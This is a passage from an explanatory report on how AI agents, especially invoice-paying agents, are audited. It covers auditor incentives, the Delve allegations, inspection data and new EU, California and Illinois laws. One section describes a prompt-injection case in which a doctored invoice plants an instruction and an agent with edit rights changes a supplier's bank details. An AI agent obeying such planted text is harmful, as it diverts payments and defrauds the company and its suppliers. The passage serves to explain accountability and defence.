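About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator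 kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

### What the trial can show about software audits

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They doubt that some parts would work alone. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and if nobody rechecked the work, an auditor could keep a higher fee without taking them.

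The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time. A city that assigned auditors to employers at random, without changing the fees or rechecking the work, should not expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

The trial shows that the same auditor may report differently when someone else chooses, pays and checks them. It also suggests that certification and a limit on consecutive years with one client are not enough, since Gujarat already had both.

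Some findings of a software audit are harder to check than pollution readings. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar figures, and a second auditor could recheck the invoice agent's payments against bank records in much the same way. But two honest teams attacking the agent might find different weaknesses, so it would be hard to base their pay on accuracy. Gujarat's auditors also knew how to take a reading, whereas many accountants don't know how to test an agent, and paying them more fairly won't give them that skill.

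The third difference is the regulator. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the factories, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a factory. By contrast, a company that volunteers for an audit of its agent can often keep a bad report private.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a US startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and similar reviews. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused the startup of writing auditors' conclusions in advance and relying on audit firms that signed them without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

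DeepDelver's main evidence is a briefly public spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. By DeepDelver's count, 494 of them were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of these contained the same sentence about security scans of devices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sentence comes from the section where a company describes its own controls, and companies that use the same software may well start from the same template.

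The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports among the drafts stated that the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 1 in 590,000 (0.95²⁵⁹). DeepDelver also found drafts that contained test results and a favourable opinion before the client had described its system.

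Still, these were drafts, and an auditor could start with a template containing the most common results and correct it after testing. Checking whether this happened would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

DeepDelver also says that Delve cut its price from 15,000 dollars to 6,000 during negotiations. The lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system. Even if the testers had received the whole 6,000 dollars, they would have earned 30 dollars an hour. DeepDelver says the client got only an automated scan. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work is a reason to ask whether anyone did it. DeepDelver also admits that the client had no time to rewrite security policies it knew were inaccurate, and adopted them anyway.

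Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false and that their reports were valid, but confirmed that a document linking to draft reports had been public by mistake. According to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, which carries TechCrunch's reporting, the company said that it offers templates, as its competitors do, and that these "are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". It also stated, "We have never signed an audit report" (Infinity Compliance (2026)), which does not answer the allegation that Delve wrote conclusions for others to sign.

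The MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. By early April the two had parted ways. According to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP, Delve was dropping audit firms it considered substandard and offering customers free re-audits, and Kaushik said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve has therefore conceded that some audit firms in its network were not good enough, but it has not said that it faked anything.

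None of these accounts describes a finding against Delve by a court or an accounting body. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says the situation is unresolved and such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

### Independence rules and peer review

If the allegations are right, the software company Delve strongly influenced who audited its customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the allegation that Delve routed customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports, and DeepDelver estimates that over 99 percent of Delve's recent clients used one of two firms. Delve replied that customers may choose any auditor. But an audit firm that gets most of its work from one software company has a reason to please that company, whoever pays the fee.

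The accountants' ethics code addresses such arrangements, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026). Before the Delve affair, the journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had warned that others may question an auditor's independence if the auditor accepts an unrealistic deadline or if the software company promises clients a favourable outcome. An accountant who endorses false claims that others make on the accountant's behalf can also be liable for them. The AICPA's clarified independence requirements for attestation work took effect in June 2026, the journal reports.

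These rules forbid some relationships but still let the client choose and pay the auditor, as does New York's independence test for hiring-tool auditors. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened US rules for financial auditors in 2002, left this arrangement in place. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

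Accounting firms also check each other. Firms in the AICPA's programme need a peer review every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm under review usually chooses and pays the reviewer, so peer review partly recreates the conflict of interest it is meant to address.

In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers to SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not name Delve, but the pattern resembles the one DeepDelver describes. A reviewer who reads only one file may not notice copying, because a copied report can look good by itself. Where the risk is high, the AICPA therefore suggests selecting several engagements, often about five, and comparing them.

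That should work well against a firm that copies everything, but less well against one that only occasionally does a bad audit. If 10 percent of a firm's audits were bad, five randomly chosen files would include a bad one only about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A reviewer who finds serious failures can criticise the firm in the peer review report, and the firm may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its completed audits. In some cases, an expert also rechecks the reviewer's conclusion.

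### Inspection by an audit regulator

Auditors of US public companies face a stricter check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, inspects their files and publishes the results. It inspects the largest firms every year. It does not inspect SOC 2 reports or audits of AI agents.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little appropriate evidence for the opinion:

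| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB (2026) points out that these deficiencies do not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose which audits to review largely by risk, so the rates would probably be lower in a random sample.

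Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB put the rate at 39 percent in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Worldwide, 35 percent of inspected audits had at least one finding that year (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). Financial auditors have detailed criteria and decades of experience, and they know that an inspector may review their work. Auditors of AI agents have none of these advantages, so it would be surprising if they did better.

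The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in a single year. EY credits its own improvement to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the combined fall at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient as a result, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

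*SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's fines against auditors also fell sharply in 2025. Because the inspection process is confidential, an outsider can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspections weakened. An inspector for AI audits would need protection from political pressure as well as from the firms.

### AIUC as tester and insurer

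AIUC both certifies and insures agents, and each role gives it a reason to be lenient in the other. If its attack tests are too hard, fewer vendors will want certificates, and fewer may buy insurance. An audit firm that thinks the tests are too easy may hesitate to say so publicly, because AIUC decides whether the firm keeps its accreditation.

An outside accreditation body, like those that oversee ISO certifiers, would remove that last conflict. But accreditation does not change who pays the certifier, and the allegations against Delve included fabricated evidence for ISO 27001 certificates as well as SOC 2 reports.

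Critics compare AIUC with credit-rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this arrangement. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team.

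AIUC's founders reply that insurance corrects the incentive, because if AIUC certifies and insures a dangerous agent, the resulting losses will cost the insurer money. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond defaulted. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of the loss it bears itself.

Suppose AIUC earns an extra $15,000 in fees by passing a weak agent, but doing so adds a 2 percent chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost of the claim is $20,000, so an insurer that bears the whole loss would do better to fail the agent. If the insurer transfers 90 percent of the risk to other insurers, its own expected cost is only $2,000, and it profits from passing the agent, at least until the other insurers notice.

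Insurance also does nothing about losses outside the policy, or about a certified company that buys no policy. The founders' argument is strongest for harms that appear quickly and are easy to price, such as a payment to a fraudster. It is much weaker for harm to outsiders who never find out that an agent caused it, or who can't prove it in court.

AIUC could support its case by publishing how many agents fail its tests, how much insured risk it keeps, and whether certified customers make fewer claims than similar uncertified ones. It could also let an outside firm repeat a random sample of its attack tests.

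### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, want auditors of advanced AI developers to disclose their financial ties to those developers. They also want standard terms of engagement that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They suggest exploring ways to make auditors' pay depend less on the developer's money. The Gujarat trial supports going further than disclosure, because disclosure alone would still let a developer replace its auditor.

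For the EU's platform audits, the European Commission could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on platforms. Under that system, X could not have replaced FTI, which had criticised its risk assessments, with an auditor of its own choice. But an auditor chosen at random may know little about recommender systems, so the Commission would need a list of qualified firms. A similar list for AI agents would be short at present, because only a few firms have full accreditation for AIUC-1.

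No authority assigns auditors to invoice agents, but the vendor's customers could set up something similar. If 200 of them each paid 500 dollars a year, they would have 100,000 dollars for an annual audit, and a committee of customers could choose the auditor. Some customers would be tempted to read the report without paying. The vendor could prevent this by adding the fee to every subscription and passing the money to the committee, as long as the vendor had no say in how the committee spent it.

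A single company can also copy parts of the Gujarat system. Its board or its bank could choose the auditor, agree the fee in advance and sign a multi-year contract that the finance department can't cancel. The SEC similarly protected Knight Capital's consultant from dismissal. A second firm could then recheck a random fifth of the auditor's work, without telling the auditor beforehand which fifth.

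## Who signs for an AI agent, and does any law require an audit?

A company needs three signed statements for an invoice agent, and an auditor can sign only one of them. Someone inside the company has to approve the agent before it pays anyone, an executive has to state that it paid correctly, and the auditor then gives an opinion on the executive's statement. New laws in the EU, California and Illinois require some of these signatures for some systems, but none requires an ordinary company to hire an outsider to check whether its agent pays the right invoices.

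| Signature | What the signer has to know | Whom the signer answers to | What a careless signature can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval to release | Test results, unsolved problems, and the permissions the agent will have | Senior management | Discipline or dismissal, and rarely a lawsuit |
| Management assertion | How the agent performed over a period, and how staff measured it | The board, the report's users, and a regulator if a law requires the statement | Claims for misleading statements, or penalties under that law |
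| Auditor's opinion | Whether the evidence supports the assertion | The client, the report's users and the auditor's professional body | Negligence claims or loss of a licence |

The approver makes a prediction based on tests, while the executive reports what happened. It is better if they are different people, because a manager who approved a release in June has a reason to play down its errors in October.

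A finance director can't personally check 60,000 payments, but can ask who measured them, which ones failed and what changed during the period. If the statement is voluntary, the consequences of getting it wrong depend largely on who relied on it. A bank that made a loan because of a false statement might sue the company. It might also be able to sue the auditor, depending on the country and often on whether the auditor knew the bank would use the report, so both sides benefit if the report names its intended users.

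### Provider, vendor and deployer

The finance director's signature also depends on other companies' work. The model provider controls the language model, and the vendor controls the agent's instructions, tools and surrounding software. The deployer decides which accounts the agent may use, how much it may pay and who approves exceptions.

Suppose a vendor's agent passes its attack tests in May, when it can read the supplier register but not edit it. In July someone in the finance department gives it permission to edit the register, to save the staff typing. In August the agent processes a doctored invoice containing an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details, and it makes the change. The vendor's certificate correctly described what the testers examined, but the vendor may not know about the new permission. The finance director has to answer for that permission, however good the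 vendor's documents are.

All three companies contributed to the loss. The model followed the instruction, the vendor's software did not filter it out, and the finance department removed the barrier that had made it harmless. Their contracts will largely determine who pays, and software vendors commonly cap their liability. A contract can also require the vendor to announce changes and hand over logs, but the deployer still has to check its own settings because nobody else can see all of them.

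The EU's AI Act makes this division in law for high-risk systems (amended text, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, must show that the system meets the act's requirements. For an agent, the provider would usually be the vendor, not the company behind the language model. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses other software for a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that bought an invoice agent and used it to rank job applicants would become responsible for the agent's compliance.

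### A statement that could turn out to be false

The finance director's assertion might read like this. The figures are invented.

> Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, our invoice agent (vendor release 4.2, using the model its provider calls version 0615) made 60,000 payments. It could read invoices, purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier register but could not change them. It could pay less than 10,000 dollars without approval, and could make at most 250 payments an hour.
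>
> We checked every payment against five criteria: it matched a purchase order and a delivery record; we had not already paid the invoice; the money went to the supplier's registered account; a named employee had approved any payment of 10,000 dollars or more; and the log showed what the agent read and did. Before the period began, we set a tolerance of 30 failed payments worth 50,000 dollars in total, with none to an unregistered account and none lacking a required approval. Eighteen payments failed, worth 21,400 dollars. All were duplicates.
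>
> This statement does not cover whether suppliers were genuine, whether goods were of the right quality, how well the agent resists planted instructions, or any other version or period.
>
> Finance director, 20 October 2026

The auditor's conclusion could then be fairly short, but a full report would also state each side's responsibilities and the professional standards the auditor followed.

> We examined the finance director's statement of 20 October 2026 for the company's board and its bank. We compared all 60,000 payments with the bank's records, and with the orders, deliveries and supplier register as they stood on the day of payment. We examined by hand 300 randomly chosen payments that had passed. We read the agent's permissions, and their history, from the live systems. We confirmed the model's version name but could not confirm that its provider had left the model unchanged.
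>
> In our opinion, the statement is fairly stated, in all material respects, measured against the five criteria and the tolerance it describes. We give no opinion on the matters it excludes, or on how the agent will perform after 30 September.
>
> Lead auditor, 15 November 2026

The tolerance needs a dollar limit as well as a count, because 30 duplicate payments of just under $10,000 each would cost almost $300,000. The exclusion for planted instructions is the most likely to worry the bank. The company could add that testers hid 2,000 such instructions in copies of real invoices and the agent followed none of them. The auditor could check that the tests took place as described.

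Compare an assertion that many companies would find easier to sign:

> Throughout the period, management maintained governance processes designed to support the responsible use of AI agents.

An auditor might support this after reading a policy and the minutes of a few meetings, even if the agent had paid 5,000 invoices twice. A strict auditor would object that "responsible" is too vague to be a criterion, but the company could avoid the objection by citing its own policy as the criterion. Knight Capital's chief executive also certified that the firm had "processes". A reader can test any such statement by asking what would have made it false. An undisclosed payment to an unregistered account would falsify the detailed assertion, but it is hard to think of any payment that would falsify the vague one.

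### Hiring and credit systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring individuals' creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements on matters such as data, logging, accuracy and human oversight.

For hiring and credit systems, the provider does this check without an outside body, though one may take part for some biometric systems. The provider's staff verify that its quality management system complies with the act, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and must keep it for ten years.

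An accountant would call this declaration a management assertion that no independent party has examined. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it assesses itself. The bank still takes a legal risk by signing, because regulators can demand the documentation and fine companies that breach these duties.

The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

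Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so the invoice company needs no conformity assessment. It would need one if it also used the agent to rate its employees' performance or to decide which individual customers may buy on credit. Around the time of the amendment, the European Commission issued draft guidelines on how to classify systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and companies with borderline agents will need them.

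### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and introduce a yearly cybersecurity audit. The audit applies to companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and to companies above the privacy act's revenue threshold that process data on 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive data on 50,000 consumers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) lists the deadlines, and law firms have set out the periods the first audits cover.

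| Yearly revenue | Period of the first audit | Certification due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $100 million | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 January 2028 to 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 1 January 2029 to 1 January 2030 | 1 April 2030 |

According to the law firm Wilson Elser, the auditor may be an employee but must be impartial and free from the company's influence. The most senior internal auditor must report to an executive who is not directly responsible for cybersecurity (InfoLawGroup's *The Essential CA Privacy Update Series Part 3*). These requirements are stricter than current US guidance on credit models but much looser than the accountants' standard of independence.

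An executive then certifies to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the information in the certification is true and that "the business has not made any attempt to influence the auditor's decisions". The quotation is from *7124(d)(4)*, myctrl.tools' copy of the regulation. The executive does not promise that every control works, as an article on LexBlog explains, so a company with poor security could still certify truthfully.

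This is less of a weakness than it seems, because the executive who signs can find out whether anyone pressured the auditor far more easily than whether every control works. If the agency later obtains the audit file, it can also see which problems the auditor reported and whether the company fixed them.

Companies must separately assess the privacy risks of certain activities, such as selling personal information or using automated technology to make significant decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing. By 1 April 2028, they must send the agency a summary and attest that they did the assessments, but they don't need an auditor. From 1 January 2027, companies that use such technology to make significant decisions must follow further rules on its use.

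If the invoice company is large enough, its cybersecurity audit could well cover the agent's credentials and its access to suppliers' personal details. The auditor would have no reason to check whether the agent paid an invoice twice. The company probably doesn't need a privacy risk assessment if the agent only pays agreed prices, but it would likely need one if the agent decided what individual freelancers earn.

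### Illinois and the largest developers

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

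Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with these and related duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

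The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer also writes the framework, so it sets many of the criteria for its own audit, as online platforms do in the EU.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027. The law does not cover a company that merely uses an agent built on one of these models. A very large company that fine-tunes one might want legal advice, because the act combines the computing used for the original training and later fine-tuning but is unclear about whose computing counts.

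The provider's audit would also reveal little about invoices. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law, is more likely to affect the invoice agent. It requires executives of companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls. An agent that pays invoices may well be part of those controls. But the auditor is looking for weaknesses that could make the accounts materially wrong, and at a large company a flaw that causes a few hundred duplicate payments might not qualify.

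### California's rules for auditors

*Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, notes that the Illinois law requires auditors to be competent but sets up no licence or registry for them. It argues that accounting firms know how to audit compliance but still have to build expertise on frontier models, while specialist testing labs have that expertise but often have research ties to the developers. The article says the law forbids such ties, which is an overstatement. The act bars financial interests but does not define them, and an unpaid research collaboration might not count as one.

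California has moved to regulate AI auditors without requiring audits. Under AB 1405, one of two laws Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without joining a state register, and the auditor must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

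The companion law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law. An audit of whether the invoice agent pays correctly probably falls outside that definition, so the auditor might not need to register.

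These two laws still let the industry assess itself, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state can't expect it to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). California may become stricter, because in an order on 18 September the governor brought some of the deadlines forward into 2027 and asked for advice on placing verifiers inside the largest developers.

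### Should the law require an audit?

When an AI agent pays an invoice twice, the company using it usually bears the loss, so the company has a reason to check the agent. Its bank and insurer can also ask for a report. A rejected job applicant has no such leverage, and may never learn that software made the decision. The case for compulsory outside audits is therefore much stronger for hiring and credit, where the EU relies on self-assessment, than for invoices. The case is also strong for the largest developers, because a catastrophe could cost more than they or their insurers could pay.

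Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that they're good. Gujarat's factories had to submit audits for years, and many of the readings were false. If every company with an AI agent needed an audit next year, there would be too few competent auditors, and the cheapest ones would probably get much of the work.

Supporters of voluntary audits can point to Underwriters Laboratories. The Korea Times article recounts how an insurance investigator opened this testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings. Insurers had good reason to support testing because they paid for the damage. Insurers of AI agents could have a similar incentive, but they have far fewer past claims to help them judge which agents are dangerous.

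California offers a legal incentive instead. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's article interprets this as possible protection for the company. But the text does not limit which side may benefit, and an audit that listed weaknesses the company never fixed could help the person suing. A cautious company might therefore fix the weaknesses or order a narrower audit.

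For the invoice agent, the bank is better placed than a legislature to prevent that. It can make a report like the one above a condition of its loan, set the tolerance, and reject an exclusion for planted instructions unless the company shows how it would stop a fraudulent payment.
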